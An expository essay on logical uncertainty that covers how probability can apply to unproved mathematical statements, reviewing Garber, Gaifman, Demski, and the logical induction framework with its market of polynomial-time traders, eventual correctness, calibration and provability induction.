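# Eventual correctness and calibration in logically uncertain reasoners with limited compute

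## Uncertainty about statements that logic has already settled

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth or falsity follows from what a reasoner already knows, but which the reasoner has not done the computation to settle. A number theorist wondering whether a particular hundred-digit number is prime is in this position, and so is a programmer who has read every line of a program but still has to run it to learn its output. Philosophers of probability have worked on the subject since at least 1950, and logicians and computer scientists have joined them. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, an AI safety research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe the subject as "the study of reliable reasoning with bounded deductive capabilities" and list it among four topics that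 bear on the design of highly reliable agents.

Logical uncertainty differs from ordinary uncertainty about the world. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire, and whose algorithm we know. We might be unsure of the output because a coin toss we didn't see determined the input, in which case somebody has to look at the coin. Or we might be unsure because the machine computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd, and we don't know which it is. We could then find the answer in a closed room with enough paper, without observing anything new, and every bit of progress on the calculation should change our opinion.

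People handle uncertainty about logically settled statements reasonably well. Near a large number N, about one whole number in ln N is prime, so a typical hundred-digit number has about a 1 in 230 chance of being prime. If its last digit is odd, the estimate rises to about 1 in 115, and if it is also not divisible by 3, to about 1 in 77. These estimates seem sensible, even though the number was prime or composite all along and the revisions used no new facts about the outside world. But standard probability theory doesn't allow them, because it requires every statement that logic has settled to have probability 0 or 1.

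### Why a coherent reasoner cannot be unsure of a theorem

Few people would want to give up the rule that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), but it causes trouble for statements that logic has already settled. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, and a theorem follows from any statement, including 1+1=2. So Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(φ), and a reasoner who is certain that 1+1=2 must be just as certain of φ. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation, so φ must have probability 0. The natural answer, 10 percent, therefore violates the rules of probability in both cases.

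The usual defence of those rules is an argument about betting. A Dutch book is a set of bets that would lose a reasoner money in every possible state of the world, and a reasoner's probabilities are coherent if no Dutch book can be made at the corresponding odds. Suppose a reasoner will buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true. If φ is false, it is false in every possible state of the world, so a reasoner who buys the ticket is sure to lose 10 cents. If φ is true, a reasoner who sells it is sure to lose 90 cents. The reasoner can avoid a sure loss only by pricing the ticket at $1 if φ is true and $0 if it is false. Coherence therefore seems to require logical omniscience, the idealisation that a reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of what it believes.

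Assuming logical omniscience is a harmless simplification for many statistical problems, but it treats a lack of computing time as a failure of rationality. In 1983 Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, called the resulting asymmetry absurd. On the standard view, it is irrational not to know the least prime above one million (1,000,003), but perfectly rational not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

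### Attempts to relax the requirement

Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem at least to I. J. Good, who in 1950 proposed a weaker form of coherence that limited reasoners could satisfy. In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the theory of personal probability, illustrated the problem with a person who must bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, that person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage wanted a theory that took the cost of thinking into account.

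*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, reprinted from 1967) starts from that wager and proposes making the rules depend on what the person knows. A person must give probability 1 to a logical truth once they know it is one, but may doubt it until then. On this reading, the betting argument never established more than that. A bookmaker has to know a digit of π to run a Dutch book against someone who is unsure about it, and a bookmaker who knows no more logic than the customer can't tell which side of the bet to take.

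The proposal fits common sense, but Garber thought it gave up too much. Coherence relative to a person's present logical knowledge has little of the mathematical structure that makes probability theory useful, and it brings the contested notion of knowledge into the foundations. He also thought a repair was urgent even for people who care only about empirical science, because of a problem raised by the philosopher Clark Glymour. When Einstein put forward his field equations in 1915, a main argument for them was that they explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Glymour had pointed out that Bayesian theory cannot make sense of this. If the evidence e is already certain, then Pr(e) = 1, and the probability of the theory h given e is the same as the probability h had before, so old evidence cannot confirm a theory. Garber argued that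 Einstein made a logical discovery in 1915 when he learned that his theory entailed the anomaly. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as the theory was written down.

One way to revise beliefs after such a discovery is to treat coherence as a goal for the end of inquiry. Whenever a reasoner learns that h entails e, it sets the probability of e given h to 1 and adjusts its other probabilities as well as it can. Garber found this rule too loose. Suppose the reasoner begins with Pr(h) = 0.4 and Pr(h and e) = 0.3. Once it knows that h entails e, the two numbers must be equal, and it can equalise them by lowering the first to 0.3, raising the second to 0.4, or moving both to 0.5. The discovery can therefore lower the probability of h, leave it unchanged or raise it, and the rule does not favour any of these. The rule fails outright in Einstein's case, because the anomaly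 was already certain. Its probability given the theory was 1 before anyone derived it, so the derivation changes nothing. More generally, the theorems of probability would hold only for the beliefs a reasoner has when inquiry is over, and would put almost no constraint on its earlier beliefs.

Garber's own solution keeps coherence and changes what counts as a possible state of the world. A scientist with a particular problem works with a short list of sentences: some hypotheses, some possible evidence, and some statements of the form "h entails e". Garber treats each of these as an atom, a sentence with no internal structure as far as the probabilities are concerned, and lets every assignment of true and false to the atoms count as a possible state. In some of those states "h entails e" is false, even if it is really a theorem. A bet against it no longer loses in every state, so coherence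 permits any probability for it. To stop the word "entails" from becoming an empty label, Garber adds one condition, a probabilistic version of the rule that from A and "A entails B" one may infer B:

Pr(A and B and "A entails B") = Pr(A and "A entails B").

He then proves that some coherent assignment satisfies this condition and still gives every statement of entailment a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except those saying that a tautology entails a contradiction. Learning a logical fact then becomes ordinary Bayesian updating on new information, so Einstein's derivation can raise the probability of his theory.

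Garber's framework shows that doubt about theorems is compatible with the laws of probability, but not how much doubt is appropriate. If "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is an atom, a probability of 10 percent is coherent, and so is 99 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues object more generally that relaxing the requirement that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) until somebody has proved that A implies B does not settle what the probabilities should be before the proof. They would be suspicious of a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that the 10^100th digit of π is a 9, but Garber's framework does not rule this out. Haim Gaifman's 2004 account came closer to arithmetic. In it, the reasoner assigns probabilities to a limited set of arithmetical sentences, and these need to be coherent only with respect to deductions within its capacity, so more capacity brings more constraints.

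Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane instead kept the full standard, accepted that real reasoners fall short of it, and proposed to measure by how much. The sure loss in a Dutch book can't measure this on its own, because doubling the bets doubles the loss, so they divide the loss by the size of the stakes. The reasoner's degree of incoherence is the largest ratio that an opponent can force, with zero meaning full coherence.

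Degrees of incoherence give a clear meaning to "nearly coherent", which the all-or-nothing standard lacks. For the digit of π, the degree is a reasoner's sure loss divided by the face value of the tickets. A reasoner who gives 10 percent to each of the ten possible digits will sell a $1 ticket on the true digit for 10 cents, a sure loss of 90 cents, and so scores 0.9. One who is certain of a wrong digit rightly scores worse, at 1. But one who picked a digit at random, became certain of it and happened to be right scores 0, so on a single statement a lucky guess scores better than a sensible estimate. The guesser's fault shows only over many digits, when nine in ten of its certainties turn out to be false. Nobody can work out these scores without first computing the digit, so a reasoner can't use them to decide what to believe before the calculation.

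### A reasoner that runs out of time

A more exact description has to include time. Consider a small program, prg. On input k, it starts with 7 and then, 10^k times, squares the current number and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed 600-digit number whose factors nobody knows. It prints 1 if the last remainder is odd and 0 if it is even. The program fits on a few lines, but no one knows a way to avoid doing the squarings one after another. On a machine that performs a million squarings a second, prg(3) takes a thousandth of a second and prg(12) takes eleven and a half days.

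Let φ now be the statement "prg(12) = 1". It is decidable, meaning that the reasoner's theory (its fixed set of axioms and rules of inference) either proves or refutes it. Any claim about what a program prints is decidable if the program is sure to stop, because a complete record of the run amounts to a proof. But Gödel showed that any consistent theory with computably listed axioms that is strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither proved nor refuted, and no amount of computing within the theory will settle them.

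Garrabrant and colleagues represent the gradual arrival of proofs with a deductive process, a procedure that outputs a batch of proved statements each day. They write D_n for everything it has output up to day n. They suggest picturing a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database. In their standard example, D_n is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that have a proof of at most n characters. A "day" is a step in a sequence and has no fixed length in hours. A proof about prg(12) that writes out every remainder runs to at least 600 trillion characters, so unless a much shorter one exists, the deductive process will output neither φ nor its negation for a very long time.

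On each day n, the reasoner writes down a probability for φ, P_n(φ), which it may revise on later days as it computes more and sees more proofs. If these probabilities converge, P_∞(φ) is their limit. Garrabrant and colleagues insist that the reasoner write out its beliefs, so that what it believes on day n is kept separate from what it could work out later with more effort. Most people would say they know that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but with a string of several dozen ones they have to stop and count. Garrabrant and colleagues' own method for choosing the probabilities, logical induction, treats them as market prices and requires that no efficient trading strategy profit from them without limit.

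This description still lacks a deadline, which Savage's bettor had. The compute budget is the computation available before an answer is due. With a budget of one minute, the reasoner can get through 60 million of the trillion squarings in prg(12), or 0.006 percent, and it must use whatever probability it has assigned to φ when the minute ends. About 50 percent seems right, since nobody knows of a pattern in whether the last remainder is odd or even. The reasoner can also see at once that "prg(12) = 0" and "prg(12) = 1" exclude each other, so their probabilities should not add up to more than 100 percent. Yet a reasoner could put 100 percent on both for eleven days, correct itself when the run finished, and hold flawless beliefs from then on, so whether we judge it a good reasoner depends on when we assess it.

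The standard of eventual correctness requires P_n(φ) to tend to 1 for every statement φ that the theory proves and to 0 for every statement that it refutes, however long that takes. The standard of calibration applies to the reasoner's beliefs at the time they are used. For example, about 70 percent of the statements to which the reasoner gives 70 percent with the budget it has should be true.

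## Eventual correctness

Eventual correctness requires that, for every decidable statement φ and every margin ε > 0, there is a day N after which P_n(φ) stays above 1 − ε if the theory proves φ, or below ε if the theory refutes it. N may depend on both φ and ε, and the definition sets no limit on its size.

A reasoner with this property will eventually assign "prg(12) = 1" a probability within one percent of its truth value and stay within that margin from then on. But this may happen a second after the run ends or ten thousand years later, and until then the reasoner may assign any probability. The definition also doesn't constrain the probabilities of independent statements, those that the theory neither proves nor refutes, so these probabilities don't have to converge.

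### Coherence in the limit

A stronger standard covers independent statements as well. It goes back to Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*, and it restates the laws of probability in terms of what a theory can prove. An assignment P of probabilities to statements is coherent with respect to a theory if

- P(φ) = 1 whenever the theory proves φ;
- P(φ) = 0 whenever the theory refutes φ;
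- P(φ or ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

A reasoner is coherent in the limit if P_n(φ) converges for every φ and the limits P_∞(φ) meet these conditions. The first two conditions amount to eventual correctness. The third adds that the limits for φ and its negation sum to 1, and that φ is never more probable in the limit than a statement it provably implies. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) describes a coherent assignment as the state of knowledge a reasoner could reach after thinking forever.

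Gaifman also showed that every coherent assignment is a probability distribution over the theory's complete extensions, with P(φ) as the total probability of those that contain φ. A complete extension consistently settles every statement the theory leaves open. If φ is independent, some extensions contain φ and others contain its negation, so the probability can be divided between them in any proportion, and limits of 2 percent, 50 percent and 98 percent for P(φ) are all coherent.

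An assignment can even put all its weight on a single extension, so that every statement has probability 0 or 1. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) build such an assignment in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. They go down a list of all statements and keep each one unless the theory and the statements already kept refute it, in which case they keep its negation. No program can do this directly, because it would have to determine which statements are refutable. But a program can keep statements provisionally and revise its choices whenever it finds a contradiction, and its choice for each statement eventually stops changing.

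The order of the list can lead the reasoner to a strange belief about an independent statement. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so adding the statement "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to it produces no contradiction. If that statement comes first on the list, the reasoner ends up certain of it. Its limiting beliefs are coherent, even though it also becomes certain, for each number n, that no proof of at most n characters leads to a contradiction. Each of these claims is a theorem that a finite check can establish.

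*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) describes a process that generates statements at random from a simple grammar forever, rejecting any that contradict those already accepted. The probability of φ is the chance that the process eventually accepts it. Theorems have probability 1 because they never contradict the accepted statements and are eventually generated, while refutable statements are never accepted and have probability 0. Independent statements get probabilities in between. Short sets of axioms are more likely to come up than long ones.

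A program can approximate these probabilities by sampling. It draws random statements until it has accepted either φ or its negation. After each draw, it searches for a contradiction for a time t and discards the statement if it finds one. Once it has accepted φ or its negation, it records which one, increases t and starts again. Demski proves that the share of samples containing φ converges to the right value. A long enough search finds any contradiction, so the share of samples with an undetected contradiction goes to zero as t grows. For independent statements, though, the limit depends on the grammar, and coherence doesn't favour one grammar over another.

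Gaifman's condition would remove some of this freedom by tying general statements to their instances. It requires the probability of "every number has property F" to equal the limit of the probabilities of "the numbers from 0 to n all have property F". Under this condition, the reasoner that was certain of the inconsistency of Peano arithmetic would have to be certain of its consistency. Mercier and colleagues prove that a coherent assignment for Peano arithmetic that meets the condition must give probability 1 to every truth about the whole numbers and 0 to every falsehood. Their proof starts with statements that a finite computation can verify and extends the result by one "for every" or "there is" at a time. No program's beliefs can converge to such an assignment, because some formula of arithmetic can always describe the limit of a computable sequence of beliefs, and Tarski showed that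 no formula picks out exactly the truths of arithmetic. Accordingly, Demski's prior, which a program can approximate, doesn't raise a generalisation to probability 1 as confirmed instances accumulate, which Demski concedes seems undesirable in some cases.

### Correct in the end, useless before the proof

Eventual correctness is easy to achieve. The simplest method, which Garrabrant and colleagues describe in *Logical Induction*, is to give every statement probability 0, work through all possible proofs, and change a statement's probability to 1 when a proof of it appears. In terms of the deductive process, this proof enumerator gives probability 1 on day n to every statement in D_n and 0 to all others. If φ is provable, it enters D_n on some day and its probability stays at 1 from then on. If φ is refutable and the theory is consistent, φ never enters, so its probability stays at 0, which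 is correct.

The enumerator's one virtue is that it never has to revise a 1. But its zeros carry almost no information, because it gives 0 to refutable statements, independent statements and theorems whose proofs it hasn't yet reached. Throughout the eleven and a half days of the run, it gives 0 to both "prg(12) = 0" and "prg(12) = 1", although the program is certain to print one or the other. It isn't coherent in the limit either, because when φ is independent, φ and its negation both stay at 0, while "φ or not φ" is a theorem and goes to 1.

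Waiting for a proof is a problem because people often want a probability so that they can avoid the computation. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives the example of an agent choosing between quicksort and mergesort for a particular dataset. Quicksort is usually faster, and the agent could find out whether it is faster on this dataset by running both, but that would take more computation than running either one alone. The proof enumerator would give 0 to "quicksort is faster here" until somebody had run both.

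Coherence in the limit doesn't prevent a reasoner from assigning incoherent probabilities while a program is still running. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, it permits even the reasoner that gives 100 percent to both outputs until the run ends, because the limit depends only on what happens afterwards. That reasoner would pay $2 for a pair of tickets, one on each output, that is sure to pay out exactly $1, while the proof enumerator would give the pair away for nothing.

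A natural repair is to require that the beliefs of day n give probability 1 to every theorem with a proof of length n or less. *Inductive Coherence* attributes this approach to Demski and objects that it doesn't solve the problem, since the probability of φ can still be arbitrary until n reaches the length of its proof. When a proof is too long to find in the time available, Demski's own procedure sensibly treats the statement exactly like an unprovable one and judges it by how well it fits the evidence. The probability of a general statement would then tend to rise as more of its instances turn out true. But Demski adds that this can't be made precise without further assumptions about the approximation, and the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee it.

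### Why no general deadline exists

An eventually correct reasoner would perhaps be more useful if, for any given φ, we could calculate a day after which P_n(φ) stays within, say, 1/4 of its limit. We could then wait until that day and read off the answer. This is possible for some reasoners and some kinds of statement, but no method of calculating such a day works for all statements.

To see why, suppose a program could calculate such a day for every φ. The reasoner's probabilities are also computable, so we could combine the two into a sorting program. Given φ, the sorter calculates the day, computes φ's probability on that day, and answers "yes" if the probability exceeds 1/2 and "no" otherwise. If φ is a theorem, its probability converges to 1, so it is at least 3/4 on that day and the sorter answers "yes". If φ is refutable, its probability converges to 0, so it is at most 1/4 on that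 day and the sorter answers "no". If φ is independent, the sorter might give either answer, but it always gives one.

No such sorter can exist for a consistent, computably axiomatised theory that contains basic arithmetic. A program can list all the theorems by working through the possible proofs, and it can list all the refutable statements the same way. But no program can take an arbitrary statement and always stop, answering "yes" for every theorem and "no" for every refutable statement, even if it may give any answer for the rest. Logicians call the two sets recursively inseparable.

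The proof constructs a program q for which the sorter misclassifies the statement "q prints 1". A program can be written to have access to its own text, so q can form this statement and run the sorter on it. If the sorter answers "yes", q prints 0, and if the sorter answers "no", q prints 1. The sorter always stops, so q does too, and basic arithmetic can prove what any program prints once it has stopped. The theory therefore refutes the statement if the sorter accepted it and proves the statement if the sorter rejected it.

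The obvious way to build a sorter is to search for a proof of φ and a proof of its negation in parallel, stopping when either is found. This works for every decidable statement, but the search never ends for an independent one, and there is no general way to determine when it can safely be stopped. If every statement were decidable, this search would be a sorter. Since no sorter exists, some statements must be independent.

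The argument uses only the probability of φ on a single day, and any margin smaller than 1/2 would work in place of 1/4. The timetable must give some day for independent statements, but it doesn't have to be right about them. So the result applies to every computable reasoner that is eventually correct, including the proof enumerator and the logical inductors that Garrabrant and colleagues construct. For the enumerator, this means that no computable function of a statement gives the time to wait before concluding that a proof will never come.

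The same reasoning shows that no program can calculate a coherent assignment directly. If it could calculate P(φ) to within 1/4, comparing the result with 1/2 would again sort the theorems from the refutable statements. Mercier and colleagues also rule out approximations to coherent assignments that only rise towards the limit, as the enumerator's do, and so give a lower bound on the probability each day. Since P(φ) = 1 − P(not φ), a rising lower bound on the probability of "not φ" gives a falling upper bound on the probability of φ. The lower and upper bounds would close in on P(φ), so a program could calculate it, which is impossible. A computable approximation to coherent beliefs must therefore be able to both rise and fall, and in general nobody can tell from its present value how far it is from the limit.

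"prg(12) = 1" is hard for a different reason, which is that the reasoner must answer before the calculation ends. Anyone can calculate in advance how long any run of prg will take, even prg(15), which would need about 32 years on the same machine.

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, a finite calculation will refute it, but nobody knows how large the first counterexample would be. If it is true, it might be provable or independent of the axioms. A reasoner deciding whether to wait can compare eleven and a half days of computing with the value of knowing prg(12), the comparison Savage wanted a theory to make. It can't do this for Goldbach's conjecture because it doesn't know how much computing an answer would take. If it has only one minute to answer, it needs a probability for both.

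### What a limit result is worth

Eventual correctness is still a reasonable first test for a theory of reasoning. A reasoner that fails it makes at least one mistake that no amount of computing will correct, such as staying at 50 percent on "prg(12) = 1" after the run has finished. *Inductive Coherence* likewise treats coherence as a reasonable requirement for a good reasoner's limiting beliefs, even though no computable assignment is coherent. Requiring that a program be able to approximate the limit can also rule out serious proposals. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a distribution that Marcus Hutter and others proposed in 2013. It has many attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Demski showed that no program can approximate it.

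Mercier and colleagues think the usual objection to long-run guarantees, Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, is too hasty, because statisticians rely on such guarantees all the time. Many standard methods are exactly valid only in the limit of infinite sample size, yet scientists use them on finite samples with good results. But large-sample theory also supplies rates of convergence, and sensible scientists trust the methods only when the rate is reasonable. Mercier and colleagues find no comparable rates for probabilities that a program can only approach in the limit, and they conclude that such probabilities are no more useful to finite beings than probabilities that arithmetic can't define at all. Conditional probabilities have the same problem, since each is a ratio of two such limits.

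The no-deadline argument strengthens their case because it rules out a rate of convergence that covers every statement, which would set a deadline for each one. Rates for restricted families of statements remain possible, as prg shows. Their verdict also applies to somebody who wants to know the limit itself. For a reasoner that acts on P_n(φ), which is available every day, the distance from P_∞(φ) may not matter, provided that P_n(φ) is sensible given the computing done so far.

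Eventual correctness doesn't tell us whether a reasoner's current probabilities are sensible. A reasoner could hold any beliefs at all for a million days, then switch to the proof enumerator, and it would be eventually correct. If it switched to Demski's procedure instead, it would be coherent in the limit. The same is true for any other number of days, so neither property rules out any answer that a reasoner might give within a fixed compute budget, and no record of its past answers, however long or bad, could show that it lacks either property. This matters most to someone who has to act on today's probability and can't undo the result.

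A more informative standard has to relate the quality of a belief to when the reasoner holds it. *Inductive Coherence* partly does this by considering sequences of statements. If a fast program can write out a sequence of theorems, the probability that the reasoner assigns to the nth theorem on day n must approach 1 as n grows, even if the proofs are far too long to have been found by then. The proof enumerator fails this test if it keeps reaching the proof of the nth theorem only after day n.

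## How logical induction learns before a proof arrives

A logical inductor passes this test, although sequences of theorems don't appear in its definition. Garrabrant and colleagues arrived at the definition by weakening the Dutch book argument, so that a reasoner fails only if some fast-running betting strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking a limited sum. Eventual correctness and the result about theorems both follow from this requirement.

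### Prices and traders

Each statement φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. Every day the reasoner publishes a price for each share and must buy or sell as many as anyone wants at that price. A price of 75 cents on day n means P_n(φ) = 0.75. Traders may also sell shares they don't own, collecting the price now and owing $1 if φ is true.

*Logical Induction* gives an example of a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Shares in "1+1=2" cost 90 cents, shares in "1+1≠2" cost 5 cents and shares in Goldbach's conjecture cost 98 cents. A trader who understands basic arithmetic and has some doubts about Goldbach buys four shares of the first statement and sells three of the second and one of the third, for a net cost of $2.47. These holdings are worth $3 if Goldbach's conjecture is true, a profit of 53 cents, and $4 if it is false, a profit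 of $1.53.

Formally, a trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day n, which is a rule that turns the prices through day n into a list of orders. The program may take longer each day, but its running time on day n must stay below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ steps. This rules out a trader that finishes running prg(n) before it trades on day n, because prg(n) takes 10^n squarings, which eventually exceeds any polynomial in n.

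The size of an order must also vary continuously with the prices. To see why, let χ be the statement "today's price of χ is below 50 cents", which arithmetic can express. A share of χ is worth $1 if its price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. A trader that buys one share below 50 cents and sells one at any other price makes at least 50 cents a day whatever prices the reasoner sets, so its profits grow without limit. A trader whose orders vary continuously can buy one share at 49 cents and sell one at 51 cents, but at some price in between it must order nothing, and the reasoner can set that price and lose nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as a limit on how precisely traders can read prices.

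Continuous traders can still profit from many pricing errors. One compares the prices of φ and "not not φ". If φ is cheaper by δ dollars, the trader buys δ shares of φ and sells δ shares of "not not φ". The two holdings cancel whether φ is true or false, and the trader keeps δ² dollars. A gap of 10 cents yields one cent, which the trader can collect again every day until the gap closes.

### What counts as exploitation

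Most statements are undecided on any given day, so the value of a trader's shares is usually uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value the shares in every world that is still plausible. A world assigns true or false to every statement. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Plausible worlds may contain contradictions that nobody has found yet. For example, while prg(12) is still running, "prg(12) = 1" is true in some plausible worlds and false in others.

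For each day n and each world W that is plausible on that day, we can add up the trader's cash and the value in W of everything it has bought and sold so far. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these totals is bounded below but not above. The lower bound means the trader risks only a limited sum. A market is a logical inductor, relative to a given deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

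Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process first lists "1+1=2" on day 11. By the end of day 10, the trader has paid $5 for ten shares, which are worthless in some plausible worlds. From day 11 on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by 50 cents on each share. After a million days it is $500,000 ahead and has never had more than $5 at risk, so it exploits the market.

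A trader making the same purchases would not exploit a market that priced an independent statement at 50 cents, because worlds in which the statement is false would always remain plausible. The trader's possible loss would therefore grow by 50 cents a day without limit.

However, a trader can make money on statements that never pay out. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", the holdings are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

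A trader can exploit the proof enumerator, which prices both "prg(n) = 0" and "prg(n) = 1" at $0 until it has a proof of one of them. Suppose the trader buys one share of each on day n. It is easy to prove that prg(n) prints 0 or 1, so the pair is known to be worth $1 long before the program finishes running. The trader repeats this for every n and, assuming the outputs have no short proofs, pays nothing for nearly all the pairs and gains without limit. In a logical inductor, the two prices on day n must add up to nearly $1 once n is large enough. Otherwise, a trader could profit by buying underpriced pairs or selling overpriced ones.

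### Buying theorems below 90 cents

Similar arguments show that a logical inductor is coherent in the limit. If the price of φ kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain 20 cents each time without ever owning more than one share. Prices therefore converge. If the price of a theorem converged to anything below $1, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, as in the 50-cent example.

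A stronger result, which Garrabrant and colleagues call provability induction, covers sequences of statements. If a polynomial-time program can write out the theorems φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, then P_n(φ_n) tends to 1. If the statements it writes out are all refutable, P_n(φ_n) tends to 0.

The proof uses a trader that owns at most one share at a time. It waits for a day n on which the nth theorem costs less than 90 cents, buys a share, and holds it until the deductive process lists the theorem. The share is then worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader has made more than 10 cents, and it starts looking for another share to buy. If the nth theorem cost less than 90 cents on day n infinitely often, the trader would make this profit infinitely often while never risking more than 90 cents. That would be exploitation, so a logical inductor can price the nth theorem below 90 cents on day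 n only finitely often. The same argument works for any other price below $1, so the prices tend to $1. To satisfy the continuity rule, the trader can buy a full share at 89 cents or less, nothing at 90 cents or more, and a fraction in between.

Suppose a program, tri, prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input but becomes drastically slower as the input grows, and the theory can't prove that this holds for every input. Each single claim "tri(n) is 0, 1 or 2" still has a proof, the record of the run, and takes almost no time to write down. By provability induction, the probability a logical inductor gives the nth claim on day n tends to 1. If the run on input n ends on day f(n), then for large n the inductor is nearly certain of the claim f(n) − n days before the run ends. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas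 to start trusting new ones before he could verify them.

Provability induction is a case of timely learning. Let φ_n be a sequence of statements and p_n a sequence of probabilities, both computable in polynomial time. A reasoner assigns p_n to φ_n in a timely manner if, for every ε > 0, there is a day N such that |P_n(φ_n) − p_n| < ε for all n > N. The pace of one statement a day is arbitrary, because the even-numbered and odd-numbered theorems of a sequence form two sequences of their own. A logical inductor must therefore eventually learn two theorems a day and, by the same reasoning, the first n² theorems by day n. This learning also persists. If the limits P_∞(φ_n) approach p_n as n grows, then the largest gap between P_m(φ_n) and p_n over all days m ≥ n also shrinks to zero.

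These results don't cover the question of which number tri prints. Whether "tri(n) = 0" is true may follow no pattern that a fast program can write out, and then there is no suitable sequence of zeros and ones for the reasoner to learn. The preemptive learning theorem applies to such cases:

lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf ( sup of P_m(φ_n) over all days m ≥ n ).

The left-hand side is, roughly, the lowest level to which the price of φ_n on day n keeps returning as n grows. The right-hand side replaces that price with the highest price φ_n reaches on day n or later. A matching equation swaps highest and lowest. Suppose the price of each statement "tri(n) = 0" sits at 1/3 for a while, on day n or later, before the run ends and moves it to 0 or 1. The two equations then imply that the price on day n must tend to 1/3 as n grows. If it kept starting at 25 cents, a trader could buy on day n and resell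 at 33 cents without waiting for the run to end. A separate theorem about statistical patterns covers whether the price would reach 1/3 at all.

### How to build one

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor for every deductive process, which shows that this demanding definition can be met. Their algorithm, LIA, merges all polynomial-time traders into one and sets prices against that trader.

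To set prices against one trader, LIA looks for prices at which the trader has nothing to gain. Such prices can be described using a rule that raises the price of each share the trader buys and lowers the price of each share it sells, by the number of shares ordered, keeping every price between $0 and $1. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this rule leaves at least one set of prices unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it can't profit in any world. For example, with a single statement and a trader that orders 0.6 − p shares at price p, the fixed point is 60 cents, where the order is zero. The fixed point may include irrational prices, so LIA searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most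 1/2^n dollars on day n, which keeps the trader's total gains below $1.

To merge the traders, LIA needs a list of them. It goes through all pairs of a program and a polynomial, runs each program for as many steps as the polynomial allows, and treats the program as placing no orders if it hasn't produced a valid strategy by then. Every polynomial-time trader appears on this list. Some would lose unlimited amounts, so LIA gives each trader a budget of b dollars and scales down any order that could take its losses beyond b in a plausible world. A trader that exploits a market has limited losses by definition, so some budget is large enough never to restrict it.

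The merged trader, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the trading firm, includes a copy of every trader with every whole-dollar budget. The copy of trader k with budget b joins on day k and has a weight of 1/2^(k+b), so all the copies together can lose at most $2. If any trader exploited the market, its copy with a large enough budget would earn unlimited profits. A fixed fraction of those profits would outweigh the other copies' losses, so the firm would exploit the market too. But LIA sets prices that keep the firm's gains below $1, so no trader on the list exploits the market.

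### The first days of learning

The definition of timely learning puts no bound on N, the day from which the reasoner's probabilities stay accurate. No general formula can give N, because a sequence may repeat one theorem every day, and the formula would then give a deadline for learning that theorem. The no-deadline argument rules out such a deadline. Section 5.5 of *Logical Induction* proves a version of that argument for theorems alone.

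The proof of provability induction shows how slow the learning might be. Suppose the proof of the nth theorem arrives on day 10^n. The 90-cent trader buys the first theorem on day 1 and is paid on day 10. It then buys the tenth theorem and isn't paid until day ten billion. Meanwhile, the reasoner can misprice billions of theorems without losing more money to this trader. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they designed their traders to make the proofs easy, and that cleverer ones would exploit the same mistakes faster. But even with the cleverest trader, the argument shows only that the mistakes must eventually stop.

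Like eventual correctness, the criterion places no constraint on any finite stretch of days. If two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues call this property closure under finite perturbations. It holds because a trader places only finitely many orders on the altered days, so changing those prices shifts its total profit by at most a fixed amount, which can't turn unlimited profits into limited ones. If the trader's later orders depend on the altered prices, it can use a stored copy of the original ones. We could therefore take a logical inductor, make it assign 100 percent probability to both "prg(12) = 0" and "prg(12) = 1" for the first billion days, and still have a logical inductor.

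Provability induction doesn't help with a single statement either. If we replace the twelfth theorem in a sequence with a falsehood, the probability of the nth statement on day n still tends to 1, because one exception doesn't change a limit. So someone who asks about the twelfth statement on day 12 learns nothing from provability induction, even if they know all the others are true.

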